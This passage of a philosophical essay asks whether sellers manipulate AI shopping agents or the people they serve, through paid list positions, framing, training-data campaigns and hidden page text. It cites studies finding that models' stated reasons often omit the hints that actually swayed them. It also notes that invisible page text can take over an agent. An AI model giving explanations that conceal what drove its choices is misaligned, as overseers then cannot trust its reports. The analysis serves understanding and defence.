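| Getting into the target's head | Only figuratively | No |
| Exploiting psychological vulnerability | Yes, if a position bias is psychological | No |
| Bypassing or subverting rational control | Yes, if the agent has any | The influence never meets her reasoning |
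| Nontransparency | Yes | Yes |
| Effect on the target | None that evidently matters to it | Perhaps a worse or dearer pair |
| For the influencer's sake | Yes | Yes |
| Making the target a pawn in a plan | Yes | Partly, since she pays |
| Low baseline expectation of influence | Doubtful, since paid placement is common | Doubtful, for the same reason |

Neither column is a perfect match. The features that concern the inside of a mind fit the agent better, but Ana bears the loss. Because no criterion is necessary, Order could still count as manipulation of either one. Combining the columns would give a stronger case, but it would extend Cohen's view, which describes how one person influences another. It might also be too broad, since many ordinary dealings would look manipulative if critics could collect the features from different parties.

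### The agent as part of Ana's mind

Ana would be the target after all if her agent were part of her own thinking. Andy Clark and David Chalmers raised this possibility in 1998 with the extended-mind thesis, which *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) explains through their characters Otto and Inga. Inga remembers things in the usual way. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes them in a notebook that he always carries and consults. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what biological memory does for Inga, so it should count as part of his mind.

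Carter and Palermos argue in *The Ethics of Extended Cognition* that if the extended cognition thesis is correct, personal assault should include intentional harm to devices that have become integrated into someone's thinking. Autonomy's *The ethics of extension* quotes a similar remark by Chalmers that stealing his smartphone would be more like assault than theft if the phone were part of him.

If Ana's agent is part of her in this way, the usual accounts of manipulation apply to her almost unchanged. The top of the list influences her the way the eye-level shelf influences a cafeteria customer, except that the influence works through a newer part of her mind. It would also be obvious why she is the one with the complaint.

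*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sets out conditions for a tool to count as part of its user's mind. The tool must be reliably available and easily accessible, and the user must automatically endorse what it provides, as Otto trusts his notebook. An agent on Ana's phone can meet the first two conditions. But people who use language models well don't automatically endorse their output, because unthinking acceptance is the main way human-AI teams go wrong. The paper concludes that a well-used model is "consulted, not extended". Most shoppers still check what the agent finds and click "buy" themselves, so they seem to be consulting it.

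Ana would come closest to meeting the conditions if she had used the same agent for years and accepted every recommendation without checking it. Letting it buy on its own would not bring her closer. Otto reads an address in his notebook and then acts on it, but if Ana's agent completes the purchase while she is asleep, she never adopts its conclusion, and the arrangement looks more like sending someone to the shop.

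Later versions of the extended mind thesis relax the conditions by letting a tool complement the brain without doing the same job, and some treat the extension of a mind as a matter of degree. José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold don't require automatic endorsement for what they call "AI extenders", and they anticipate manipulation through the extender as one of the risks. But the looser the conditions, the less clear it is that influencing the tool is the same as influencing the person. Critics of the extended mind have argued since at least 2001 that something may be closely coupled to a person's thinking without being part of it.

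*The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) tries to avoid that dispute by arguing that anyone who systematically disrupts an AI system owes a justification in proportion to the damage, even if the system only supports someone's reasoning from outside. This could give Ana a complaint without treating the agent as part of her mind. But the argument fits an attack on her agent better than it fits Order, where the agent keeps working as before.

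The argument from assault has the same limitation. If Otto's notebook is part of his memory, someone who secretly changes an address in it is tampering with his memory. But if a museum prints a flattering poster and Otto copies a line from it into the notebook, the museum has influenced him as posters influence everyone. Order and Frame resemble the poster, because they reach the agent as ordinary reading material. Changing the notes that Ana's agent keeps about her would resemble changing the address. So even if the agent is part of Ana's mind, influencing it isn't automatically assault or manipulation, and we still need the usual accounts to determine which influences are objectionable.

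Another doubt is whether devices are enough like bodies or brains. An episode of Philosophical Disquisitions (2017) on extended cognition discusses whether pain matters to assault and whether it matters that people can replace their devices. Ana can switch to another agent in an afternoon. The model behind her current agent may also serve millions of other people, and it would be odd if one set of software were part of all their minds. Capriati (2026), in *Review of Cyborg Rights*, worries more generally that rethinking personal integrity in this way could lump together things that should stay separate.

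The purchase might still be Ana's own act even if the agent is not part of her mind. In *Proxy Responsibility*, Garcia-Godinez (2026) analyses cases in which one party authorises another to act for it, such as a landlord who sells a property through an estate agent. He argues that the landlord is the author of the sale as long as the estate agent stays within the power the landlord granted. Yet the estate agent makes independent decisions, and is neither an instrument like a map nor part of the landlord's mind.

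This fits Ana's delegation better than Otto's notebook does, but Garcia-Godinez requires both parties to be capable of intentional action and to accept their roles. That brings back the doubts about whether an AI agent has a mind. A person can also be the author of a purchase without being the target of manipulation. If someone tricks the estate agent into accepting a low offer, it is the estate agent who holds the false belief, even though the sale may still be the landlord's.

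### The agent as part of Ana's situation

In a 1978 paper, the philosopher Joel Rudinow described a case with a go-between, which Noggle retells in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A malingerer feigns a suicide attempt to get into a psychiatric ward. He fools a police officer, who takes him to the hospital, reports that he is suicidal and asks for his admission. The psychiatrist isn't fooled, but the hospital's rules force her to admit him at the officer's request.

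Noggle thinks the malingerer manipulates both the officer and the psychiatrist. He gives the officer a false belief, which is psychological manipulation. He exploits the system around the psychiatrist without changing her beliefs, which is situational manipulation. The political scientist William Riker studied similar political tactics, such as gerrymandering and poison-pill amendments, and described them as "structuring the world so you can win".

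In Ana's case, the marketplace corresponds to the malingerer, the agent to the officer, and Ana to the psychiatrist. The agent's choice changes what Ana gets, or at least what the agent offers her, just as the officer's request changes what the psychiatrist has to do. The manipulator doesn't have to affect the thinking of the last person in the chain.

The comparison also avoids the dispute about machine minds. Suppose the hospital replaced the officer with a screening program, and the malingerer learned which answers trigger an admission. The psychiatrist would be in the same position as before, whether or not the program had beliefs. Ana's complaint could likewise be valid even if the sceptic is right about her agent.

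The comparison fails in several places, however. Ana chose her agent and asked it to act for her, but the officer doesn't work for the psychiatrist. The hospital's rules force the psychiatrist to act against her own judgment, even though she knows what is happening. No rule forces Ana to approve the cart. She approves it because she doesn't know what is happening, and she has no view about this pair to override. The malingerer also puts on an act, whereas nobody in the six cases makes a false statement.

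The cases differ most when Ana's agent buys without asking her. The psychiatrist admits the patient, so the malingerer gets her to do something. But if Ana has approved a budget in advance, she does nothing after the marketplace arranges its list. The marketplace has changed what happens to her, but it has manipulated her into an act only if her agent's purchase counts as hers. Garcia-Godinez's account of proxies could justify counting it as hers, if an AI agent can be a proxy. This problem doesn't arise when Ana approves the cart herself.

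Some philosophers wouldn't call the psychiatrist's case manipulation. Claudia Mills prefers to reserve the word for attempts to change the internal features of someone's choice, such as beliefs and desires. Cohen thinks this use is too narrow to fit ordinary speech, and his example supports him. A couple is discussing a family camping trip that only one of them wants. The keen partner calls out, "Hey kids! Who wants to go on a camping trip?" The children cheer, and the reluctant partner correctly decides that going is better than disappointing them. Nobody has a false belief and the decision is sensible, but the keen partner has plainly manipulated the other.

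A wider use of the word risks counting too much as manipulation, because people change one another's circumstances all the time. A stranger who buys the last pair of headphones changes Ana's options without manipulating her. The seller in Data sheet also changes what her agent puts in the cart. The situational reading needs an extra condition to separate these cases from Order, perhaps that the third party exploits the agent's tendency to respond to something irrelevant to Ana's request. An agent could meet this condition without having a mind, since a burglar can exploit a faulty lock. But the condition depends on an account of what the agent should respond to, which a description of Ana's situation alone can't provide.

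Noggle also doubts that the line between psychological and situational manipulation is clear. If someone threatens to end a friendship, he changes the other person's real options, which looks situational. Yet he seems to interfere with her psychology at least as directly as Iago interferes with Othello's by dropping a handkerchief where it will mislead him. With AI agents, the line is even harder to draw. The marketplace's list is part of Ana's surroundings, but it is also the material her agent reasons from, and so part of the agent's psychology, if it has one.

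### Could anyone wrong the agent itself?

A seller could wrong the agent only if the agent had interests or some other claim to moral concern. The capacities that Chai and Railton describe don't establish this, since a robotic vacuum cleaner has some of them and nobody owes it honesty. Whether AI systems could have experiences or welfare is a larger question, but even if they could, it isn't obvious how choosing the wrong headphones would hurt Ana's agent, which doesn't pay for them or wear them. Perhaps an agent could have an interest in doing its job well, but Ana has a complaint whether or not it does.

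### Which reading each case needs

The cases Order and Kind steer fit the situational reading best. The marketplace and the charity both exploit the agent's preference for certain positions in the list to change what Ana gets, and it doesn't matter whether the agent believes anything about the list. The charity's good motive may affect whether its steering is wrong, but not whom it steers. If the agent were part of Ana's mind, both cases would be ordinary nudges of Ana.

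Frame makes more sense with the agent as the target, because the seller's sentence works only if the agent interprets it. A functionalist can say that the agent gives a familiar fact too much weight. A sceptic has to rely on the situational reading and treat the sentence as another lever. If the agent passes the wording on to Ana, the wording acts on her own mind and no special reading is needed. Jongepier and Klenk, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, imagine a modern Iago who alters the messages that Othello and Desdemona exchange through a voice assistant, and there too the machine is a channel and the target is a person.

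In Prior, too, the agent has to be the target, because the seller aims to change what the agent expects of the brand. A bare language model stores lasting knowledge in its weights, the numbers set during training, and only further training can change it there. An expectation stored that way is hardly Ana's own, and she cannot cross it out as Otto could cross out an address. The extended-mind reading is more plausible if the expectation is in notes that her agent keeps for her and that she relies on without checking.

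In Tie, the situational reading can explain how the marketplace determines which pair Ana receives, but she has no reason to mind. If anything went wrong in the choice itself, it was that payment decided it when the evidence didn't show which pair was better. That claim is about how someone influenced the agent, so it requires treating the agent as the target. A sceptic about machine minds can therefore reasonably say that nobody manipulated anyone here.

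Every reading should count the data sheet as legitimate. This is easy if the target is the agent or Ana's extended mind, because the seller offers evidence about what she asked for. The situational reading needs its extra condition to reach the same result, because the data sheet can change Ana's purchase as much as a place at the top of the list can.

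## Manipulation as bypassing reason or hidden influence

Many philosophers think that manipulators bypass the target's reasoning or damage it. They would start with the fact that putting headphones at the top of a list is not an argument for choosing them. But they disagree about what bypassing or damaging reasoning involves, and their accounts differ on which cases count as manipulation even when only humans are involved.

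### Skipping deliberation altogether

If manipulation literally bypasses reason, a manipulator makes someone act without any input from that person's deliberation. The stock example is subliminal advertising, in which a message too brief to notice makes someone want a cola, though real subliminal advertising almost certainly has no such power. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, mentions two examples that are more drastic. In one, a man has gadgets that let him control another person's decisions by acting on that person's brain. In the other, a dean hires psychologists to brainwash an unproductive academic into working hard.

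In Gorin's counterexample, Jones is running for president and needs the support of religious conservatives, so he quotes Scripture at his rallies, although he doubts that God exists. Some of them vote for him because he seems to be one of them. Jones has manipulated these voters without bypassing their reasoning, since his plan depends on their noticing the references, inferring that he shares their beliefs and treating that as a reason to vote for him.

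Everyday tactics such as guilt trips and exaggeration raise the same problem, because the people they target still think about what to do. Noggle points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that none of these tactics would count as manipulation if manipulation had to work the way people imagine subliminal advertising does.

### Influence that stays hidden

Perhaps a manipulator only has to escape the target's notice. The political theorist Alan Ware suggested in 1981 that the target of manipulation doesn't know or understand how someone is influencing her. Alan Strudler wrote in 2005 that someone manipulates a person if he changes her behaviour by steps that work only because she doesn't know about them. He didn't claim that all manipulation works this way.

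Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, give the most influential account of manipulation as hidden influence. They define manipulating someone as intentionally and covertly influencing her decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. An influence is covert if she isn't conscious of it and couldn't easily become so by trying to work out what was affecting her. They think nutrition labels aren't manipulative, because the labels help people slow down and think, but that putting healthier food at eye level plausibly is, although its benefits might justify it.

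The standard objection to defining manipulation as hidden influence is that nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are hard to miss. Susser and colleagues suspect that someone who openly tempts or guilts another person has usually tried to conceal the tactic and failed. On their view, once the target knows about the tactic, she can take it into account like any other influence, so the manipulation hasn't succeeded. That may be true of a clumsy guilt trip, but it isn't true of the teenager who nags openly for a phone and gets it on the ninth day. Other philosophers say that the manipulator's intention, rather than the tactic, must be hidden, but the teenager's intention is as obvious as the nagging.

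### Too little reflection

Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it doesn't "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's "capacity for reflection and deliberation". He deliberately leaves "sufficiently" vague because how much reflection is enough depends on the question at hand. Subliminal advertising is clearly manipulation, a sign warning of deer clearly isn't, and a website redesigned to draw customers to its most expensive products is borderline. He adds that the mark of manipulation is often that people later feel betrayed, with good reason.

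Sunstein raises a difficulty for his own definition. Some judgments, such as being drawn to a food or a person, are properly automatic. Suppose a friend uses vivid pictures to put someone off a dish she loves. This might be manipulation, but her taste for the dish was never supposed to depend on reflection, so it is odd to complain that the friend engaged her reflection too little.

The definition can also count too much as manipulation. An applicant who dresses up for an interview hopes to make an impression that has little to do with how he will look or work on an ordinary day. Hardly anyone would call that manipulation. Sunstein can say that the interviewer still gets enough opportunity to reflect, but then the verdict depends mostly on what "sufficiently" means.

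### Responding worse to reasons

Joseph Raz wrote that manipulating someone "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". This description also covers too much if every non-rational influence perverts a decision. It would include showing a graphic picture of a smoker's lungs to someone who already knows the risks, and perhaps even asking a child how he would feel if someone took his toy.

Some later versions require manipulation to impair the target's reasoning. Jason Hanna suggests that manipulators intentionally use non-rational means that make the target's deliberation worse. Gorin has instead proposed that manipulation deliberately fails to track reasons, whether or not it subverts anyone's rationality. In 2025, Massimo Renzo argued that a manipulator intentionally interferes with the target's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she fails to do what she has reason to do or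 does it for the wrong reason. For Renzo, the manipulator uses the target's reasoning rather than bypassing it, and this is central to his view of why manipulation is wrong.

A case from Gorin, which closely resembles Frame, shows the advantage of this approach. A ninety-year-old patient insists on a scarce and expensive treatment that her doctor considers futile. He has no intention of providing it but doesn't want to hurt her by saying so. He tells her, truthfully, that 10% of patients don't survive the treatment, when he could have said that 90% do. She decides it is too risky. The doctor has exploited a weakness she already had, without frightening her into a panic or setting off a compulsion. As a result, she chooses against her firm view that no chance of better health is futile.

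Gorin also gives cases that are hard to explain on these accounts. In one, a man plans to tell a friend an outrageous lie in two months. To earn her trust, he spends those months giving her sensible advice and sound arguments, but he has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. She had good reasons for everything she did, including trusting him. Gorin thinks the man still manipulated her, because he cared only whether his arguments would work on her, not whether they were good. That verdict is hard to reach on Renzo's account, since the friend's reasoning never fell short.

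The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects more generally that these accounts don't say which reasons matter. A person has moral reasons and self-interested ones, and what she has reason to do may differ from what she believes she has reason to do. This is easier to settle for an AI agent than for a person, because the agent has a job. The reasons for Ana's agent are whatever bears on her mandate, which doesn't include who paid for the top slot.

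### Whose reasoning?

If the reasoning that counts is Ana's, then the list, the return rate and the articles about the brand all bypass it, because she doesn't read them. The accurate data sheet bypasses it too. Sunstein's definition gives the same result, because neither the top slot nor a battery test that Ana never sees engages her capacity for reflection. Any account that condemns the data sheet fails the control case. Under such an account, a seller could avoid manipulating Ana only by waiting for her to look at the headphones herself, which would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

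Looking at the agent's reasoning gives more sensible results. Gorin describes rational capacities as the capacities to revise beliefs logically, compare options against one's own values, adjust to new information and act on the resulting judgment. A shopping agent does something like this on Ana's behalf, whether or not machines have minds. The data sheet gives the agent relevant information, but the top slot gives it little.

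Telling the agents in the mock shop to ignore position did not remove most of its effect. If the agents had been treating position as weak evidence of quality, the influence would have passed through their reasoning, and the instruction should have removed most of it.

Frame is a harder case. The agent reads that nine in ten buyers keep the headphones, takes this as a sign of quality and prefers them. This looks like what the voters did when Jones quoted Scripture. The seller hasn't manipulated the agent if manipulation has to bypass its reasoning, but may have if manipulation only has to make that reasoning worse, because the rival's return rate was the same.

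### What an agent's explanation reveals

An agent can write out its reasons, as the agents in the mock shop did before each choice. These explanations might seem to show how an influence worked. If the agent mentions satisfied buyers, the seller's sentence presumably worked through its reasoning, whereas a slot it never mentions presumably bypassed that reasoning.

Experiments on language models suggest that neither inference is reliable. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their step-by-step explanations gave other reasons for the choice. The researchers read 426 explanations for answers that followed this bias or a similar one, and only one mentioned the bias.

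Models that reason at length before answering do somewhat better. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic put hints about the answer into questions and examined cases where the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Both models are now old, and the test used quiz questions rather than shopping tasks. Still, the unacknowledged hints closely resemble what happens in Order, where a position helps decide the answer without appearing in the explanation.

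People have the same problem. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported a study in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

An explanation can also be true but leave out what made the difference. "Nine in ten buyers keep it" may well be part of why Ana's agent chose the pair. But the same was true of the rival, so that alone can't explain the agent's preference. A controlled comparison like the price audit by Buecheler and colleagues can show what did make the difference, even though the agents in that audit gave no reasons.

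Such an experiment shows that the wording affected the choice, but not whether it worked through the agent's reasoning or bypassed it. This is a serious practical problem for any account of manipulation that depends on that distinction. An account based only on whether the agent responded worse to the facts is much easier to apply.

### Hidden from whom?

The hidden-influence account raises a similar question about who the target is, but with one more possible answer. A third party could hide an influence from the agent, from Ana or from every human reader.

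In Order, the agent can see the order of the list but not that a seller paid for first place. In Frame, it can see the wording of the return rate but has no sign that another wording would have led it to choose differently. The influence in Prior is the most deeply hidden of the six cases. If the favourable articles reached the agent in training, it may be unable to trace its expectation back to them, let alone to the company that funded them.

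Strudler's test asks whether the influence works only because the target is unaware of it. For the agent, the answer in Order is mostly no. In the mock shop, a "Sponsored" tag cost a product less than a place in the top row gained it. For Ana, the answer may well be yes. If she knew that her agent had chosen a pair because of a paid slot, she could tell it to look again. The marketplace's influence on the agent would survive disclosure, while its influence on what Ana buys might not. (This doesn't clear the marketplace of manipulating the agent, since Strudler offers his test as only one way of identifying manipulation.)

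By Susser and colleagues' standard, an influence is hidden from Ana if she couldn't easily have become aware of it. This is better than asking whether she saw it, because she didn't see the data sheet either. Ana could open the data sheet, read that the battery lasts 40 hours and understand why her agent was impressed. She could also open the list in Order, but she wouldn't learn from it that someone had paid for first place or that her agent leans toward that slot. So this standard can separate the two cases even with Ana as the target. Its weakness is that it depends on her expertise. If the data sheet consisted of frequency-response curves that only an audio engineer could interpret, Ana would find it harder to understand what had swayed her agent, but the influence would be no more manipulative.

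Text that only an agent can see raises the question of whether it matters that no human is likely to read it. A web page can contain sentences that never appear on the screen because they sit in the page's code or have the same colour as the background. If such a sentence replaces Ana's instructions, the seller has taken over her agent, which is a different matter. But suppose it only praises the headphones, and does so truthfully. The agent can read it as easily as any other sentence, but Ana, a rival and a consumer watchdog could all look at the page and have no idea why agents favour this product.

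That seems worse than Frame, where anyone can read the seller's sentence and object to it. But being invisible to people can't be what makes the text manipulative, because shops routinely put prices, stock levels and specifications in a page's code for search engines to read, and describe pictures in text for blind customers' software. Invisible praise is suspicious because the seller could have put it on the page and preferred that people not see it. That is evidence about the seller's intentions, but whether the praise distorts the agent's choice depends on what it says and how the agent responds.

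### Didn't Ana agree not to look?

A seller might reply that Ana chose not to see the details, since she delegated the shopping to avoid reading lists and return rates. On this view, she reasoned for herself when she decided to use an agent, so nobody has bypassed her reasoning since.

On this view, the data sheet no longer counts as manipulation. But if Ana's one decision to delegate counts as engaging her reasoning about whatever her agent later reads, then the paid slot and the invisible praise aren't manipulation either. The account would go from classifying all six cases as manipulation to classifying none.

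The seller has to make a claim about what Ana agreed to. Sunstein says that people who object to manipulation as disrespectful should ask whether the chooser consented to it, or whether the manipulator could properly infer her consent. Agreeing not to look is different from agreeing to what others do unseen. A man who sends his son to buy fish has agreed not to inspect the stall himself, but he hasn't agreed to let the fishmonger keep yesterday's catch at the boy's eye level because boys take what is in front of them.

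The seller's inference is stronger for practices that Ana knows about. Most shoppers know that companies pay for prominent placement, and if she keeps using an agent on a marketplace that labels paid placements, she has arguably accepted some of this. But she would also need some idea of how agents react to placement, and few people know that one model favours the top left corner of a page and another the slot beside it.

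A hidden influence stays hidden even if the person genuinely consents to it, just as someone who agrees to wear a blindfold still can't see. Consent therefore matters more to whether the marketplace did anything wrong than to whether it manipulated anyone.

### The six cases

The version that works best for an AI agent combines Gorin's idea about method with Hanna and Renzo's requirement that the influence do damage. A third party manipulates an agent if it deliberately steers the agent by a method that would work whether or not the product suited the mandate, and the agent responds worse to its reasons as a result. This definition can be applied without guessing how the influence passed through the agent's reasoning, and the influence doesn't have to be secret.

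| Case | Manipulation of the agent? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Yes | The slot favours whichever pair is in it, and the agent gives it weight |
| Frame | Yes, if the wording sways this agent | The agent treats equal return rates as unequal |
| Prior | Partly | The articles are evidence, but the agent may mistake one seller's campaign for many independent opinions |
| Data sheet | No | The test helps only if the headphones do well in it |
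| Kind steer | Yes | The charity uses the same method as the marketplace |
| Tie | No | The two pairs are equally good, so the agent neglects no reason |

The marketplace in Order shouldn't be cleared of manipulation just because it wants only the fee and doesn't care whether agents choose badly. That indifference could be a defence on a strict reading of Renzo, who says that manipulators act in order to make someone fall short. But Marcia Baron argues that manipulation needs only the aim of getting someone to do what one wants, together with recklessness about how one does it. A marketplace that sells slots because they work, without ever asking why they work, fits her description.

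It also doesn't matter in Order whether the paid slot happens to contain the best pair. If it does, the agent makes the right choice partly for the wrong reason, which Renzo counts as falling short. Tie is different, even though the slot also decides the sale there, because when two pairs are equally good, the slot displaces no better reason and the agent has to break the tie somehow. This defense of Tie fails once the first pair costs a dollar more, because an agent that still picks it is responding worse, even though the marketplace has done nothing differently.

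In Frame, the same sentence from the same seller manipulates an agent that runs on GPT-4o but has no effect on one that runs on Llama-3.3-70B. The seller probably doesn't know which model the agent runs on. It seems fair to say that the seller tried to manipulate both agents and succeeded with one.

The verdict on Kind steer depends on which reasons matter. Ana has reason to protect her hearing, even though she didn't mention it, so the charity might claim that it helped her agent respond better to her reasons. Her mandate covers fewer reasons, because she asked for a good pair at a certain price and nothing suggests that she wants a volume limit. But even on the charity's view, the agent chose the pair because it came first, not to protect her hearing. This seems to be manipulation, whether or not the charity was justified.

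This version makes at least two mistakes, however. The first is that it misses a seller who tells the truth now in order to deceive later. Suppose a headphone maker publishes accurate data sheets for a year so that agents will learn to trust it, and plans to exaggerate in December. Each data sheet is a good reason to buy, so on this account nothing is wrong until the exaggeration appears. If Gorin is right about the man who gave his friend sound advice, the manipulation began much earlier. Making the seller's motives decisive would catch this case, but it would also risk counting ordinary data sheets as manipulation, since most companies publish them to sell headphones.

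The account's other mistake is that it finds manipulation where nobody has grounds to complain. Allouah and colleagues deliberately moved products around their mock shop, with no regard for which was best, and this changed what the agents chose. By this account, they manipulated their agents thousands of times. But the agents weren't buying for real customers, so nobody lost anything. The account misses this difference because it applies in the same way whether or not the agent is serving someone like Ana.

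## Manipulation as trickery, pressure or induced mistake

An agent that responds worse to its reasons has made a mistake, and several philosophers define manipulation by the mistake it induces. The target may end up with a false belief, a misplaced emotion or a desire she knows she shouldn't act on. She may also give too much weight to something that hardly matters. This last mistake is the most likely one in Ana's six cases, because nobody tells her agent anything false.

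### Moving someone away from an ideal

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers. Each lever has an ideal setting, and manipulating someone means trying to move a lever away from that setting. Beliefs should be true, and the person should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what she believes she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the facts and draw her attention to what matters most.

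This definition covers cases that seem to have little in common. A swindler lies to a bank customer by posing as a police officer. Others can manipulate without lying. A charity collector doesn't mention how much of each donation goes on salaries and other overheads. Satan reminds the fasting Christ that he could turn stones into bread, hoping to strengthen a desire that Christ believes he shouldn't act on.

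Noggle's example of sulking is the closest to Order. Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and on Gretel's turn Hansel sulks because he wants Chinese food. He wants his preference to count for more than it should on her turn. He isn't trying to change her beliefs, since she already knows what he would like. In Order, the agent's mistake is likewise to give too much weight to something, in this case a slot that a seller has bought. It has no false belief about the list, since the pair really is first.

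Noggle adds in a footnote that, because few people have ideal beliefs or emotions, a manipulator tries to make the target fall further short of the ideal than she already does. This makes Order harder to classify. An agent that favours the first slot would have given position just as much weight if the marketplace had shuffled the list, and another seller would have benefited. So the marketplace has arguably only decided who profits from an existing weakness, without making the agent any worse at choosing.

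That defence is about the agent's general habits, but the complaint is about one purchase. The agent put this pair in the cart partly because it was listed first, and it was listed first because the marketplace sold the slot. The marketplace deliberately caused that mistake, even if the agent would otherwise have made a similar one in another seller's favour.

Claudia Mills gave a narrower account in 1995, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A manipulator offers "bad reasons, disguised as good, or faulty arguments, disguised as sound", and knows they are bad. The idea of a disguise fits Order well because a shop's list looks like a ranking by suitability, so a paid place can pass for a recommendation. A "Sponsored" tag would remove the disguise, although in the mock shop a labelled slot was usually still worth having.

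In Frame, the seller gives a good reason, since a 90% keep rate does count in favor of a pair of headphones. But it counts equally in favor of the rival's pair, and the wording hides that. Noggle's main objection to Mills is that some manipulators offer no reasons at all. Someone who provokes another person's anger, for example, may not be trying to persuade them of anything.

If Ana approves the purchase herself, she may make a mistake of her own, because she probably believes that her agent chose the pair on its merits, and in Order that is partly false. But the marketplace may never have thought about what she believes. In 1996, Noggle hesitated to use "manipulation" for changing someone's circumstances rather than influencing the person directly, and compared the difference to that between herding cattle and riding a horse. By that distinction, the marketplace influences the agent directly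 but changes Ana's circumstances.

### Whose standard makes it a mistake?

People disagree about what is relevant to a decision and how angry or hopeful someone ought to be. Noggle therefore had to say whose ideals count, and he chose the influencer's. On his account, a manipulator tries to move the target away from what the manipulator himself thinks is ideal for her.

He gave two reasons. First, lying works the same way. Someone who says what he believes to be false is lying even if it turns out to be true, and an eccentric who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat isn't lying. Second, people can follow a rule against manipulation only if they can tell when they are breaking it, and a speaker knows what he thinks is relevant to a listener's decision even when he doesn't know what actually is.

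On this view, the same technique can be manipulative or innocent. A speaker might describe starving children vividly so that a listener gives their suffering the weight the speaker thinks it deserves. Noggle calls this "non-rational counselling". If the speaker used the same description to distract the listener from a decision about something else, that would be manipulation.

Werner (2024) argues in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* that this standard excludes some obvious manipulators. He imagines a racist school principal who talks down to a student from an oppressed group because he thinks fear is the proper attitude for her. The principal is moving her toward his ideal, so on Noggle's account he isn't manipulating her. Werner's more extreme character, Egon, thinks other people's minds are in their ideal state whenever they serve him. On Noggle's account, Egon could lie to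 people and play on their emotions without manipulating them.

A marketplace manager with Egon's outlook might sincerely believe that the ideal shopping agent buys whatever earns the marketplace most. Noggle could reply that this isn't a belief about what is ideal for the agent or for Ana. But he would then need a test for which beliefs qualify, and Werner doubts he can give a plausible one without considering whether the beliefs are valid.

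For people, the obvious alternative is an objective standard, but Noggle thought this unpromising because no procedure settles what is relevant to what. An AI agent's mandate is a third possible standard, because it already determines which reasons the agent should respond to.

The choice of standard changes the verdict in three of the six cases. The objective standard is what is in fact true and best for Ana, even if she asked for something else.

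| Case | Third party's standard | Objective standard | Agent's mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | No, if the seller thinks its wording gives the pair the credit it deserves | Yes, if the wording sways the agent | Yes, if the wording sways the agent |
| Prior | No, if the seller thinks its brand deserves the agent's favour | No, if the brand is as good as the agent expects | Yes, if the agent mistakes one campaign for many independent opinions |
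| Kind steer | Probably not, since the charity thinks safety deserves more weight | Doubtful, since the safer pair may be best for Ana | Yes, since first place is no reason to choose a pair |

In Frame, the two return rates are equal, however highly the seller thinks of its own product. In Prior, the objective standard and the mandate differ because an expectation can be true and still rest on badly weighed evidence. Ana wants her agent to weigh the evidence well because it won't always reach a true expectation by luck.

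Kind steer is hard to judge even by the charity's own standard. The charity wants the agent to end up with the safer pair, but it presumably doesn't think an agent should choose headphones because they come first. Noggle has objected similarly to some nudges because they fail to draw attention to facts that are "true and relevant". Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, replies that a cafeteria manager who promotes salad wants students to eat it, and that their choosing it for a poor reason is an unintended side effect of his method. If manipulation requires aiming to induce a mistake, the charity doesn't manipulate the agent, even though its method works only because the agent makes one.

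The mandate is the best of the three standards for an AI agent, but a seller can't see all of it. If Ana has said she would like a popular model, a seller's claim that its headphones are a best seller is directly relevant. The same claim might mislead an agent whose principal cares only about sound. A seller could therefore inform one agent and mislead the next without knowing it, which is the kind of result Noggle wanted to avoid. But the broad outline of the mandate is easy to guess. Anyone selling headphones to agents can assume that the agents' principals want good ones and don't care who paid for first place.

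### Can anyone pressure an agent?

Pressure seems to work without trickery. In an example from the medical ethicists Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a doctor makes clear he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course but takes it to stay on good terms with him. Refusing would have been awkward, though not overwhelmingly difficult. Faden and her colleagues placed this kind of manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion. Most philosophers who discuss pressure say only that it is one form of manipulation among others.

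Klenk objects that Noggle's early account doesn't capture manipulation by pressure. For example, Mark, a horrible cook, tells his wife Carola to eat the lunch he made or he will hurt himself. He is plainly manipulating her, but he doesn't seem to be trying to give her a false belief or an inappropriate emotion.

Noggle's 2025 book, *Manipulation: Its Nature, Mechanisms, and Moral Status*, offers a way to unite trickery and pressure through his Mistake Account, according to which manipulation is influence that operates by inducing a mistake. In trickery, the mistake is a faulty mental state. In pressure, it is akrasia, or weakness of will: acting against one's better judgment. For example, a parent who gives in to a teenager's nagging and buys a phone still thinks it is a bad idea. Noggle explained temptation this way in 1996, and in the book he extends the explanation to tactics such as nagging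 and emotional blackmail.

The claim that pressure always works through akrasia, or acting against one's better judgment, is the weak point, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Cohen has questioned it. Carola might sensibly judge that a bad lunch is better than an injured husband, and the patient might reasonably value the doctor's goodwill. Neither would then be acting against their better judgment, yet Mark and the doctor would still be applying pressure. Noggle could say that Carola gives Mark's threat more weight than she thinks it deserves, but the example doesn't require that.

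Most of these tactics have little effect on a shopping agent. It has no friendship with the seller to protect and doesn't have to live with anyone's sulking. It also doesn't get worn down by resisting. The philosopher Michael Cholbi suggests that people sometimes do, and that they then give in and form intentions that don't reflect their considered values.

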